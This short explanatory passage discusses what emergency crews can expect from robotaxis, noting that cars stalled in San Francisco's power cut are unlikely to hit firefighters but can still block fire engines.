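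Emergency crews need to know whether a robotaxi will stop, follow a hand signal or move out of the way. A stationary car, like those stuck in San Francisco's power cut, is unlikely to run over a firefighter but can still block a fire engine. Crews who are right to trust a car not to hit them could therefore still be wrong to expect it to clear the road.
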